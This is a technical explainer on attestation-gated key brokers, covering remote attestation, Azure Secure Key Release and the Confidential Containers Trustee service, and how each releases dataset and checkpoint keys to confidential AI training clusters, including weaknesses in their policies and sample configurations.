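# Attestation-gated key brokers and the release of training secrets to AI clusters

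## How a key broker releases keys to verified machines

An attestation-gated key broker is a service that releases a decryption key only to a machine that has proved which software it runs, using a report signed by the machine's own hardware. Ordinary key services release keys to anyone with a valid credential, so a thief with a stolen password or access token can get the key. A key broker also checks the machine's software. Cloud companies offer such brokers, including Azure Secure Key Release, and open-source projects such as Confidential Containers publish brokers that anyone can run.

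Most of these services unlock one virtual machine or container at a time, but training a large AI model takes thousands of servers, or nodes, working on one job for weeks. They all need the same training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer often rents those servers from another company, whose administrators could read the data and weights. Encrypting the stored files does not remove that risk, because a processor has to decrypt them before it can compute with them.

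### Trusted execution environments and measurements

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to prevent the machine's owner and operating system from reading or altering its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) relies on three properties of a TEE: the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host never has, detects tampering with that memory, and produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Early TEEs such as Intel SGX protect a single process. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attributes SGX's limited adoption to complex development, poor software compatibility and slow performance. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX instead protect a whole virtual machine (a confidential VM), including its operating system, so existing programs run unchanged.

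A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and configuration loaded into the machine. Changing one byte of the software changes the hash. The measuring has to happen in layers, because software cannot credibly vouch for itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the example of a device whose read-only boot code measures the bootloader before starting it; the bootloader then measures the operating system kernel before starting that. (The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, published this document in January 2023 as RFC 9334.)

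This design has two limits. A matching hash identifies the software but doesn't show whether it has bugs, so somebody still has to audit the source code and confirm that the measured binary was built from it. A launch measurement also doesn't cover what people do to the machine afterwards. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that schedules containers across a cluster, can open a session inside a running confidential VM and read its data, even though the VM passed attestation at boot. They address this by measuring the application separately and releasing keys only to it.

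### The roles in remote attestation

Attestation means proving to a remote party what a machine is running. RFC 9334 is an informational document, not a standard, but its names for the parties are widely used. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, a signed report of its measurements. The verifier checks the evidence against the hardware maker's keys and against reference values, the known-good measurements. The relying party uses the verifier's findings to make a decision. A key broker is a relying party, and in some products it also contains the verifier. In one of RFC 9334's use cases, a manufacturer's service releases a machine-learning model, or the key to it, after a device passes attestation.

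The verifier usually issues its findings as an attestation token, a signed set of claims such as the type of TEE or the value of a measurement. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the findings to reach the broker. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a token back and presents it to the broker. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the broker, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result directly. The passport model lets a machine present one token to several brokers, but the machine can become less trustworthy while its token is still valid, and this risk grows with the token's lifetime.

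Each route involves two sets of rules, which may have different owners. The verifier applies one set to check whether the evidence is sound, and the broker applies the other, called the release policy, to determine whether a machine with those claims may have a particular key.

### A release, step by step

The typical exchange runs as follows, though products differ in detail. The sequence matches the reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), except that it adds the nonce from RFC 9334.

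1. The machine asks for a key, and the broker replies with a nonce *n*, an unpredictable number that it uses once. This stops replay. An attacker may have recorded valid evidence last month, before someone compromised the machine, but the old evidence does not contain today's *n*.

2. Software inside the TEE generates a fresh key pair, a public key *pk* and a private key *sk*. The private key never leaves the TEE.

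3. The software passes a hash of *n* and *pk* to the hardware, which signs it together with the measurements *m*. The evidence is then Sign(*m*, H(*n*, *pk*)), sent along with *pk* itself. This stops substitution of the key. Programs outside the TEE carry all of its network traffic, and without the binding they could swap in a public key of their own.

4. The verifier follows the signature up to the hardware maker's root certificate, recomputes the hash, and compares *m* with the reference values. This stops substitution of the machine or its software. An emulator has no signing key that leads back to the maker, and an altered program yields a different *m*.

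5. The broker applies the release policy to the verified claims. This stops genuine machines that have no business with the key.

6. The broker wraps the requested key *K*, which means that it encrypts *K* under *pk*, and sends the result. This stops interception. The host and the network see only ciphertext, and the TEE recovers *K* with *sk*.

Binding the public key also protects against a dishonest machine that forwards the nonce to an honest one and returns the honest machine's evidence as its own. The broker wraps the key it releases to the honest machine's *pk*, so the dishonest machine cannot unwrap it. An ordinary encrypted web connection (TLS) alone would not give the same protection, because the connection could end in a program outside the TEE.

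Step 5 is easy to neglect when the hardware checks look thorough. Birkholz and colleagues warn against a policy that treats every device from one manufacturer alike, because a company may want only the laptops it owns on its network, even if other laptops are healthy. They also note that physical possession of a device makes further attacks possible. Anyone can buy a server with a TEE and boot the approved software on it, so there is good reason for a policy on valuable weights to require checks of who owns the requesting machine and where it is.

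The exchange also has gaps. A nonce proves that the hardware signed the evidence recently, but the values inside may date from the last boot, and the machine's state can change right after signing. The six steps also don't protect the machine from a false broker. An impostor could supply a key it already knows, and the machine would then encrypt its saved weights with that key. The machine therefore needs to authenticate the broker too, for instance with a certificate included in the measured software.

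### Exporting a key and decrypting on request

In the sequence above, *K* leaves the broker. A machine that receives *K* can decrypt everything encrypted under it for as long as it keeps a copy, and the broker cannot take the copy back. Alternatively, the broker can keep its master key to itself, often in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. The owner encrypts each file under a separate data key, wraps the data key under the master key, and stores the wrapped data key beside the file. To read the file, a machine passes attestation and sends the wrapped data key to the broker, which unwraps it and returns it encrypted under the machine's *pk*.

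The machine still receives a key, but that key opens only one file or one batch of files. The broker can log every request and refuse the next one. However, the machine depends on the broker each time it needs a new data key.

Keeping the master key inside also moves the point of attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that the condition for decryption changes from knowing the key to having authorization in the policy of the key service. Their example is a thief who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and grants himself decryption rights with one policy edit. They compare three places for the key service:

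- The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, and it is exposed to that edit.
- A custom service on the owner's machine avoids the edit, but the owner then has to build the key protection and the evidence checks correctly.
- A custom service inside the TEE keeps the key within the protected boundary throughout, at the price of awkward engineering, because some TEEs have no persistent storage.

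For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. That is plausible for a service that loads a model occasionally, but it would be much harder on a training cluster that restarts failed nodes at all hours.

### Attesting a GPU alongside its CPU

Training does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so evidence about the CPU covers only part of the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode must attach to a confidential VM, whose driver negotiates keys with the GPU to protect the data that passes between them. The factory burns a unique identity key into each chip. At boot, the GPU derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, then signs a certificate for that key with its identity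 key. A verifier inside the confidential VM sends a nonce and gets back a signed report with 64 measurement records. It follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It then checks for revoked certificates through one NVIDIA online service and downloads reference values from another. The GPU report alone would show only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere, but the CPU's evidence can cover the software that ran these checks, which ties the GPU to the VM.

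A release policy has to require attestation results for both the CPU and the GPU. If the GPU's confidential mode is off, host administrators can read the GPU's memory directly, but a policy that checked only the CPU would still allow the key to be released. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a documentation page for Confidential Containers, describes proof of both CPU and GPU state before any secret is released.

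Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, because confidential mode on their eight-GPU server did not support more. Asad and Grunseid have since run all eight GPUs of a newer server in confidential mode, with encrypted links between them, and measured a training overhead of about 10 to 13%. They attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Their study covers one server and leaves out the time attestation takes, so it doesn't show how much time a broker adds when many servers start together.

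### What a training run needs to keep secret

A training secret is a key or credential that a training run needs. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a news report on OpenAI's 2024 account of its training clusters, reports that the company stores credentials and secrets in key management services. The four kinds of secret below differ in how widely they are shared and how long they last. The entries are based on the usual layout of a large training job, and individual clusters will vary.

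| Training secret | Machines that hold it | How long they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the dataset | Every node that reads training data, often all of them | The whole run, and again for later runs on the same data |
| Key to the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | Every node that saves or restores part of the model, and later the machines that test or serve it | The whole run; the key stays sensitive as long as the weights do, possibly for years |
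| Credential for joining the cluster | One node each, if the operator issues them singly | Minutes, with a new one after each restart |
| Keys for traffic between nodes | The two ends of a connection, or every member of a group | One session or one job, from hours to weeks |

A thief would most want the checkpoint key, because anyone with that key and a copy of the encrypted files can decrypt the model. Changing the key later doesn't protect files already copied. Unlike the dataset key, the checkpoint key doesn't have to exist before the run starts, so a TEE can generate it and no person ever has to handle it. The dataset's owner encrypts the data beforehand and then has to get the key to the nodes. Nodes can agree on traffic keys among themselves once they have checked each other's attestation, so the broker has little to do beyond admitting them.

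### Calls for attested accelerators

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) is the best-known request for GPU attestation. It proposed that each GPU should have its own cryptographic identity and prove its authenticity and integrity cryptographically, and that weights should stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. Owners could then encrypt weights for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs, making them "decryptable only by GPUs belonging to authorized parties". OpenAI presented this as a goal for research and investment. It described confidential computing on GPUs as "still nascent" and expected the GPU versions to have vulnerabilities, as the CPU versions had.

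In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a paper that also addresses this subject, drawing on a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five security levels for model weights. For the top two levels, which are meant to withstand state-sponsored thieves, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, with a weight-encryption key that the TEE generates and stores. The two publications are not independent, because the chief executive of Pattern Labs co-wrote the RAND report, according to the company, which is now called Irregular. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that owners of dangerous models may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of pretraining, even from their own staff, but they do not cover how to design such training.

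Hardware sellers have since adopted the argument. NVIDIA writes that model providers require cryptographic guarantees against extraction when their models run on infrastructure that others control. In January 2026 it announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that, according to VentureBeat, extends confidential computing across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. That would protect a whole rack as one unit instead of a single server. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, which concerns finished models on customers' premises more than training.

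### Four questions for every broker

Brokers that follow the same six steps can still give very different protection, depending on the answers to four questions.

If the company that hosts the machines also runs the verifier, relying on a token means trusting that the company is honest and that its signing key is secure.

Who holds the key? Anyone who can reach it outside the broker can decrypt the data without any attestation at all.

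Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who can modify policies or reference values compromises the whole process. The hardware still produces accurate evidence, but the broker releases the key to whatever machine the attacker has listed.

RFC 9334 includes an unreachable verifier among the ways attestation can fail, and GPU attestation can also fail if NVIDIA's certificate or reference-value services are down. Nodes that already hold an exported key can keep working during an outage. A node that reboots during the outage loses its copy of the key and has to wait for service to return, and in a tightly synchronised training job the other nodes may have to wait with it.

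## Azure Secure Key Release

Azure Key Vault is Microsoft's cloud service for storing keys. Its Secure Key Release feature makes it a key broker by exporting a key from an HSM to a TEE whose attestation token satisfies the key's release policy. Microsoft's verifier, Microsoft Azure Attestation, issues the token, and the TEE usually runs on a server rented from Microsoft.

Azure uses key release automatically when a confidential VM with an encrypted system disk boots. According to Microsoft, Azure Attestation checks the VM's firmware measurements and issues a token, which Azure exchanges for the keys that unlock the disk. An application inside the VM can also request its own key, such as the key to a training dataset. This takes more preparation, which Microsoft's walk-through for AMD SEV-SNP machines explains step by step.

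### One release from start to finish

The customer first gives the VM a managed identity, an account in Microsoft's identity service, Entra. Azure attaches the account to the VM, so nobody has to store a password there. The customer grants this account only the `release` permission on the vault, then creates a key in the HSM, marks it exportable and attaches a release policy.

Inside the VM, a Microsoft client program collects the hardware's report and sends it to Azure Attestation. If the evidence passes, the service returns a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed claims. The sample token in the walk-through has dozens of claims, including the VM's unique ID, its launch measurement, its firmware version numbers, and whether debugging is off. It also includes `x-ms-runtime.keys`, a list of public keys whose matching private keys the VM holds.

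A script in the VM then requests an Entra access token from Azure and calls the key's release operation, with the access token in the request's header and the attestation token in the body. Key Vault checks that the account has the `release` permission and compares the attestation claims with the policy.

If both checks succeed, Key Vault searches `x-ms-runtime.keys` for public RSA keys marked for encryption and takes the first suitable one, which in the sample is `TpmEphemeralEncryptionKey`. It ignores another RSA key nested under `x-ms-isolation-tee` in the token, even though that key has the same marking. Order matters when a developer adds keys to `x-ms-runtime.keys`, because the VM needs the private key that matches the one Key Vault picks.

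An RSA private key is too long to encrypt directly under another RSA key of similar size. Key Vault therefore encrypts the exported key under a temporary AES key and encrypts that AES key under the VM's RSA key. The VM reverses the two steps and then holds the exported key, which makes Azure's design the exporting kind of broker. Secure Key Release works only for keys, so a customer who wants to protect a password or an access credential this way has to encrypt it under a releasable key and store the ciphertext elsewhere.

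Key Vault signs its response and includes the certificates needed to check the signature, so the VM can detect a false broker. Microsoft's sample script prints the response without checking the signature and relies on the encrypted connection alone. A production client should verify it.

The exchange differs from the general pattern in two ways. First, Key Vault does not send a nonce in the walk-through, and the nonce field in the sample token is empty, so only the token's expiry date limits its age. Second, the link between the hardware and the wrapping key is indirect. Azure's confidential VMs have a virtual TPM (vTPM), a software version of the security chip that records what a computer boots. According to Intel, on Azure machines with its TDX processors, Microsoft's paravisor creates the vTPM's attestation key, and the hardware's report covers the public half of that key. The paravisor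 is a layer of firmware that runs inside the VM, beneath the customer's operating system. The wrapping key in the sample belongs to the vTPM, so the customer depends on that firmware to keep the wrapping key's private half secret.

### The policy language

A release policy is a list of authorities, meaning verifiers whose tokens Key Vault should accept, with conditions for each. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* defines the format. If the policy lists authorities *A*₁ to *A*ₖ with conditions *C*₁ to *C*ₖ, Key Vault accepts a token *t* when

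issuer(*t*) = *A*ᵢ and *C*ᵢ(*t*) is true, for at least one *i*.

Each authority has either an `allOf` list, in which every condition must hold, or an `anyOf` list, in which one is enough. A condition consists of a claim's name, an operator and a value, which can be a string, number or Boolean. Dots in the name indicate nested claims. If the token lacks the claim, the condition fails. Policies cannot refer to items in an array.

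The walk-through's policy is a short JSON file with one authority and an `allOf` list of two conditions. Written out as a rule, it releases the key when:

```text
issuer = shared Azure Attestation service, West Europe
AND x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-attestation-type = "sevsnpvm"
AND x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-compliance-status = "azure-compliant-cvm"
```

In the file, the condition on the attestation type is `{"claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-attestation-type", "equals": "sevsnpvm"}`, which requires a genuine AMD SEV-SNP machine. The condition on the compliance status requires Azure Attestation to have judged the machine a compliant Azure confidential VM. Neither condition covers the customer's operating system, the training program or the owner of the VM. Any compliant VM on Azure therefore satisfies this policy, including one that a stranger has rented to run key-copying software.

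A tighter policy needs a claim that identifies the workload, and such a claim is hard to find for confidential VMs. The launch measurement is available, but Microsoft describes the measurements in the hardware report as those of the VM's firmware. The vTPM records later boot stages in numbered registers, but the sample token lists only which registers Azure Attestation covered (0 to 7), not their values, so the policy cannot check them. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a policy that requires a particular VM ID. That excludes the stranger's machine, but an administrator can still install different software on the approved one.

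Tying a key to particular software is easier with containers than with confidential VMs. On Azure Container Instances, which runs containers without the customer managing a VM, the claim `x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata` holds a hash of a policy describing the containers and their configuration. A release policy that requires this hash ties the key to that set of containers. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release with Confidential containers on Azure Container Instance (ACI)* adds that these containers don't use the vTPM and firmware layer that confidential VMs use, so the customer relies on less of Microsoft's code.

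The published examples need checking before use. One policy for confidential VMs requires the top-level claim `x-ms-attestation-type` to be `sevsnpvm`. In the walk-through's sample token, that claim is `azurevm`, and `sevsnpvm` appears only inside `x-ms-isolation-tee`. Key Vault would reject that token and withhold the key, which is a safer error than releasing a key wrongly.

### Three conflicts in the documentation

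Microsoft's pages contradict each other on three points about what a policy can express. The grammar page, as it stood in August 2026, is the best guide to two of them but only partly resolves the third.

The grammar page permits nesting `anyOf` and `allOf` and gives examples two levels deep, although Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* includes a comment that users cannot nest or combine them "yet". With nesting, policy writers can require a TEE type and accept either of two measurements. An authority cannot have `anyOf` and `allOf` side by side at its top level, so one has to go inside the other.

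The formal grammar for release policies lists seven operators, including `notEquals`, `greater` and `exists`. The text below it allows only `equals` "in the first iteration", and the walk-through repeats this restriction. However, an example for Intel SGX uses `greater` to require a minimum security version. The two explicit statements are more credible than the example, especially since the page has other mistakes, so policy writers should assume that only `equals` works until a test shows otherwise.

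Hardware makers fix security flaws by issuing firmware with a higher version number, so the natural rule is "this version or later". With only `equals` available, the customer has to list every acceptable version and add each new one when Azure installs it. If the customer is late, healthy machines lose access to the key.

**Other verifiers.** The feature page answers "No" to the question whether customers can bring their own attestation service. According to the grammar page, Key Vault "may work with any attestation server's tokens" that meet these requirements:

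- The token has an issuer claim (`iss`) that matches an authority in the policy.
- The issuer publishes its signing keys through OpenID Connect, a standard for identity services, with a certificate that leads back to DigiCert, the only public certificate authority that Key Vault trusts for this purpose.
- The token has an `x-ms-runtime` claim with a list of keys, including an RSA key marked for encryption.

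Intel runs a competing verifier, Intel Trust Authority, which it says is designed to work with key stores such as Azure Key Vault. The service also has an adapter for Microsoft's token format, and Intel says the adapter's tokens use a signature algorithm compatible with existing Azure Attestation applications. Neither company demonstrates a Key Vault release with an Intel token. The technical requirements allow an outside verifier, but Microsoft does not promise that one will work. A customer whose security depends on an independent verifier would have to test the combination and accept that Microsoft might not support it.

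### Identity and attestation together

Key Vault requires both an Entra access token and an attestation token. Someone who steals the access token cannot use it to release the key from a laptop, because the laptop has no acceptable attestation token. The short policy above accepts any compliant confidential VM, so only the `release` permission on the Entra account prevents other people's VMs from obtaining the customer's key.

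The protection is much weaker against the customer's own administrators. Suppose an attacker takes over an administrator account that can create VMs and edit the vault's permissions. The attacker starts a new confidential VM with software of their choice, gives its managed identity the `release` permission, and requests the key. Both checks succeed because the policy accepts any software and the attacker controls the identities, so attestation adds almost nothing. A policy that requires a particular container hash would stop this attack, unless the attacker can also edit the policy.

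The two authorisations also give little protection against malicious software inside an approved VM. A sufficiently privileged program there can request the access token from Azure and run the attestation client, just as the legitimate script does.

### A token that lasts eight hours

An Azure Attestation token is valid for eight hours, and Microsoft offers no way to change that. During that time, the VM can reuse the token to request the same key or others whose policies the token satisfies. This reduces the load on the verifier and lets the VM keep requesting keys during a short verifier outage.

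If a thief presents a stolen token, Key Vault still wraps the key for the original VM, which makes the theft less dangerous.

The greater risk is that the original VM could become untrustworthy while its token is still valid. If it obtains a token at 9 a.m. and AMD announces a serious flaw in the VM's firmware version at 10 a.m., Azure Attestation might start refusing such machines at once, but Key Vault would keep accepting the token until 5 p.m. A shorter token lifetime would narrow that gap, but it would do little against an intruder who breaks into the running VM, because the VM's boot measurements would still pass.

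Customers therefore need a faster way to cut off a machine, and the identity check provides one. If they withdraw the VM's `release` permission or disable the key, Key Vault should refuse the next request, regardless of the token's age. Neither measure affects keys the VM has already received.

### Policies that someone can rewrite

Key Vault's response in the walk-through includes the key's release policy with the default setting `"immutable": false`. Microsoft's command-line reference page, *az keyvault key*, states that a release policy can be changed until it is marked immutable, and never after that.

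A mutable policy is only as strong as the controls on the accounts that can update the key. An attacker with such an account could replace a strict policy with the short one above and then carry out the attack with the new VM. If Key Vault does accept outside verifiers, it might be even simpler for the attacker to run a verifier with a suitable certificate, add it to the policy as an authority, and sign whatever claims the policy requires.

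Making the policy immutable prevents this, but it creates a lot of work when software changes often. If the policy requires an exact container hash, each new release of the training program needs a new key with a new policy. The customer then has to re-encrypt the data, or at least the smaller keys that protect it, under the new key. A policy that requires exact firmware versions creates the same work whenever Azure updates its servers.

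One compromise is to make the release policy immutable, include only stable conditions in it, and put the changing ones in the verifier's rules. Azure Attestation lets customers create their own attestation provider, an instance of the service with rules about which machines get a token. The immutable policy would name that provider as its only authority. However, an attacker who can edit the provider's rules can admit a machine the customer never approved. For a checkpoint key that has to stay secret for years, a strict immutable policy and a new key for each software release may be worth the work. For a dataset key that many changing programs use, most customers would probably choose a mutable policy and restrict who can edit it.

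### GPU evidence

Microsoft lists SGX enclaves, TPMs, AMD SEV-SNP VMs and a few related technologies that Azure Attestation can verify. The list does not include GPUs, and the sample token has no GPU claims. A release policy that relies on Microsoft's own verifier therefore has no documented way to require that a machine's GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode. Azure does rent out confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs, and *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), a slide presentation by Azure's chief technology officer, lists the H100 machines as generally available.

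The policy language itself could handle GPU claims. Intel (2026) describes a combined token in which Intel Trust Authority reports on a TDX machine and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. The token has one true-or-false claim for the overall GPU result, `nvgpu.x-nvidia-overall-att-result`, and separate claims for each GPU. A policy could use Key Vault's existing operator and dot notation to require the overall claim to equal `true`.

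Using such a token with Key Vault remains a theoretical possibility. The token would have to meet Key Vault's format and certificate requirements, and Intel does not show its Microsoft-compatible adapter carrying GPU claims. Intel's combined token also covers TDX processors, whereas Azure's confidential H100 machines use AMD processors.

A customer could instead have software in the confidential VM check the GPUs before it requests the key, using a local verifier like the one Gu and colleagues describe. Key Vault would then depend on that software to actually perform the check. The release policy would need to identify the software, but the standard token for a confidential VM makes this difficult. An intruder who controls the VM could remove the GPU check and still receive the key.

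### Key Vault Premium and Managed HSM

Microsoft offers Secure Key Release in two products. Key Vault Premium is a shared service with HSM-backed keys. Managed HSM gives each customer a separate cluster, and Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes its additional controls. The release policy works the same way in both products, so they differ in who controls the key store.

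| | Key Vault Premium | Managed HSM |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Service that many customers share | Cluster of HSM partitions for one customer |
| Permission to release a key | Vault access policy, which the customer sets through Azure | Local roles, independent of Azure's general role system |
| Recovery of the cluster | Microsoft operates the service | Requires a secret, the security domain, that the customer creates and keeps |
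| Proof that a key is in the HSM | No documented equivalent | Key attestation |

The local roles matter most against a compromised administrator. In Managed HSM, broad rights over a company's Azure account do not by themselves include the right to use its keys, so the attacker also has to compromise someone with a role in the HSM. Recovering the security domain, which protects against a different danger, requires a secret split among several people. Microsoft states that it cannot recover the cluster or decrypt the keys without the security domain.

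Managed HSM also has a preview feature that keeps keys on the customer's own hardware outside Azure. Azure forwards requests to that hardware. The key never enters Microsoft's systems, which may appeal to owners of valuable model weights, but Azure therefore cannot export it to a VM. Microsoft limits the feature to operations that protect stored data and does not mention key release among them.

### Trusting one company in several roles

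A customer of Secure Key Release has to trust AMD or Intel for the processor and Microsoft for almost everything else: the host, the firmware inside a confidential VM, the verifier, the identity service and the key store. Someone who could sign false attestation tokens and obtain an access token for the right account could request a key without any TEE, and control of the key store would make even those tokens unnecessary.

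Microsoft also runs the sensitive parts of these services in TEEs to protect them from its own staff. Azure Attestation checks evidence, applies policies and signs tokens inside an SGX enclave, so Microsoft claims that its operators cannot tamper with the service. It says Managed HSM similarly uses SGX to isolate requests and access control from staff, even those with physical access to the server.

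Customers can check part of the claim about Azure Attestation. The certificate for a token's signing key includes an SGX report on the verifier itself. A customer can validate the report, confirm that it covers a hash of the signing key, and compare its MRSIGNER with the expected value. Microsoft provides that value through a support request, so the comparison requires trusting Microsoft.

These checks leave two gaps. First, MRSIGNER identifies the signer of the enclave's code, Microsoft, and would be the same for any other program Microsoft signed with the same key. Checking it therefore offers some protection against a rogue operator but very little against Microsoft itself, whether the company acts by choice or under a government's order. Second, a false token used to obtain a key would go to Key Vault, and the customer could not inspect it.

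Russinovich presents Microsoft Signing Transparency as a remedy for the first gap. Microsoft would record its service code and the measurements in a ledger that nobody can alter, and customers or their auditors could see what has run. This would make a change to the code much harder to hide. Auditors would still have to read the code, and a recorded change could do damage before anyone noticed it.

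An independent verifier would divide control between the cloud provider and another party. When Intel announced its own verification service, it quoted Microsoft on customers' demand for "separation of duties" between the two. The separation would still be incomplete on an Azure confidential VM, because an outside verifier that checks the vTPM relies on an attestation key created by Microsoft's paravisor.

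### What key attestation adds

Managed HSM's key attestation lets a customer check the key store with evidence from Marvell, which makes the HSM, as well as from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes the procedure. The customer runs a command that downloads the key's properties, a signed statement from the HSM and the necessary certificates. A script then checks one certificate chain up to Marvell and another up to Microsoft, and prints the key's attributes. The customer can read the script and run it on their own computer.

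A successful result is good evidence that the key is in a genuine Marvell HSM and that Microsoft did not substitute a key from ordinary software. It is best to run this check before the customer encrypts anything with the key, because a bad result then only means making a new one.

The check covers much less of the later release. Microsoft does not list the release policy among the things the script validates, and the signed statement does not record which machines have received the key. An exportable key can leave the HSM by design, so a successful result does not show that the HSM has the only copy.

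## The Confidential Containers key broker service

Confidential Containers is an open-source project for running containers inside confidential VMs, and Trustee is its key broker. Customers can run Trustee on any machine they choose, whereas Microsoft runs Azure's verifier and key store. A company that rents servers from a provider can therefore keep the verifier, release policies and keys away from that provider, but must then protect all three itself.

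The project relies on Kata Containers, software that gives each Kubernetes pod (one container, or a few that run together) its own VM. On a server with a TEE, that VM can be confidential. Trustee can also serve confidential machines that don't use Kata. Red Hat (2026) sells a supported version of Trustee.

### Trustee's services

The key broker service (KBS) receives every request from a guest, the confidential VM that needs a secret. It forwards the guest's evidence to the attestation service, which verifies it using known-good measurements from the reference value provider service. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* presents the design as an implementation of the IETF's attestation architecture, RFC 9334.

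Two more programs run inside the guest. The Attestation Agent collects the hardware evidence, and the Confidential Data Hub requests secrets and decrypts them for applications. Each secret is a "resource" with a three-part path of repository, type and tag, such as `default/enckey/key.pem`.

An application that expects an ordinary Kubernetes secret can use a sealed secret, which holds the resource's path instead of the key. In Red Hat's June 2026 description, sealed secrets are unsigned. Someone who can edit them in the cluster could therefore substitute the path of another resource that the guest is allowed to receive.

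### Request, challenge, attestation, response

*KBS Attestation Protocol*, the specification by Ma, Hunt and colleagues, has four steps:

1. In the request, the guest sends its protocol version and TEE type, such as `snp` or `tdx`.

2. In the challenge, the KBS replies with a nonce and a session cookie, an identifier that the guest attaches to its later messages.

3. For the attestation, the guest generates a temporary key pair inside the TEE. It puts the public key, `tee-pubkey`, and the nonce in a block of data, and the hardware signs a report that includes a hash of that block. The guest sends the block and the report to the KBS, which passes the evidence to the attestation service.

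4. In the response, the KBS returns a signed attestation token, which can also carry `tee-pubkey`.

The guest can now request a resource by its path. If the resource policy allows the release, the KBS encrypts the resource under a fresh symmetric key and encrypts that key under `tee-pubkey`. Trustee is therefore an exporting broker, like Azure Secure Key Release.

Guests often need several secrets. To avoid the delay of repeating the whole exchange for each one, they can present the session cookie or the attestation token with each new request. The specification describes the cookie as usually short-lived and recommends the token for longer sessions. Its sample token has timestamps eight hours apart, which matches Azure's fixed lifetime, but this is only an example. A long-lived token carries the same risk here as on Azure.

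Trustee's protocol avoids two weaknesses of the Azure walk-through. The nonce shows that the evidence is recent, and on most TEEs the hardware's report covers the wrapping key directly. For Azure guests, however, Trustee accepts evidence from Microsoft's virtual TPM, so the customer still depends on Microsoft's firmware.

The protocol runs over HTTPS, which lets the guest check that it has reached the right broker. The guest needs the broker's certificate or public key for this check. The specification does not define how the guest gets it, leaving that to other mechanisms such as the init-data described below.

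### Two policies and a trust vector

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware report measurements in different formats. If the rule for releasing a dataset key had to handle all of them, its author would need to understand every platform and revise the rule whenever a new one arrived. Trustee divides the work between two policies:

- The attestation policy compares the measurements with reference values and converts the result into a standard set of ratings.
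- The resource policy uses those ratings to decide whether a guest may have the particular resource it requested.

Both policies use Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program for evaluating access rules. Before either policy runs, verifier code for the platform checks the hardware's signatures and extracts the claims. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* says that the attestation policy depends on how a guest boots, while the resource policy usually depends on the workload. The default attestation policy covers SNP and TDX guests that Kata starts, so most users need to write only a resource policy.

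The standard set of ratings is called a trust vector. The IETF draft *Attestation Results* (2026) defines four rating tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. "Affirming" means the verifier found the evidence acceptable under its rules, and "contraindicated" means it found a reason for distrust. The vector has ratings for eight aspects of a machine, including its hardware, configuration, file system and executables, but Confidential Containers does not use all eight.

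Each rating is a number with a fixed meaning. For executables, a rating of 2 means that the machine loaded only recognised, approved programs during boot. It does not cover programs that start afterwards.

Rego can express rules that Azure's policy language cannot reliably express. Confidential Containers' *Deploy Trustee in Kubernetes* (2026) gives the example of a rule that accepts any secure-processor firmware above version 1.30.

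The ratings depend on the quality of the reference values. Without those values, the attestation service will usually rate a guest as contraindicated. According to Kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), a cloud provider's account of its own deployment, most deployments involve more work on reference values than on policy code. Each approved kernel or firmware update can require new values, and an old value left on the list continues to admit the old software.

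### A resource policy for a dataset key

This policy combines conditions from the project's examples with an invented path for a training dataset's key:

```rego
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow = false

allow if {
    data.plugin == "resource"
    data["resource-path"] == ["training", "keys", "dataset"]
    cpu := input.submods.cpu0
    cpu["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    cpu["ear.status.executables"] == 2
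}
```

The `default` line refuses every request that no rule allows. Every condition inside the braces must hold for the rule to allow a request. The first two lines limit the rule to one stored resource. The remaining lines check the processor's section of the attestation token for an affirming overall status and a value of 2 for executables.

The project's examples need testing before use, as Microsoft's do. Some name the result `allow` and others `allowed`. The processor's section is `cpu0` in the sample policies but `cpu` in the path for init-data. In Rego, a condition that refers to a missing field fails, so a wrong field name in the policy above would block the release. But a condition with `not` in front of it succeeds if the field is missing, so the policy could release a key by mistake.

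Another example is supposed to restrict requests to a repository called "red". It checks position 1 of the resource path, but Rego counts from 0, so position 1 holds the resource's type. Someone who copied the rule could release keys from any repository that had a type called "red".

### The default resource policy

By default, the KBS releases any resource to any guest whose evidence does not come from the sample attester, a test program that generates fake evidence. The request must therefore come from a TEE, but that TEE could be running any software. As with Azure's short sample policy, a stranger's rented VM would qualify, if the stranger could reach the KBS and knew the key's path.

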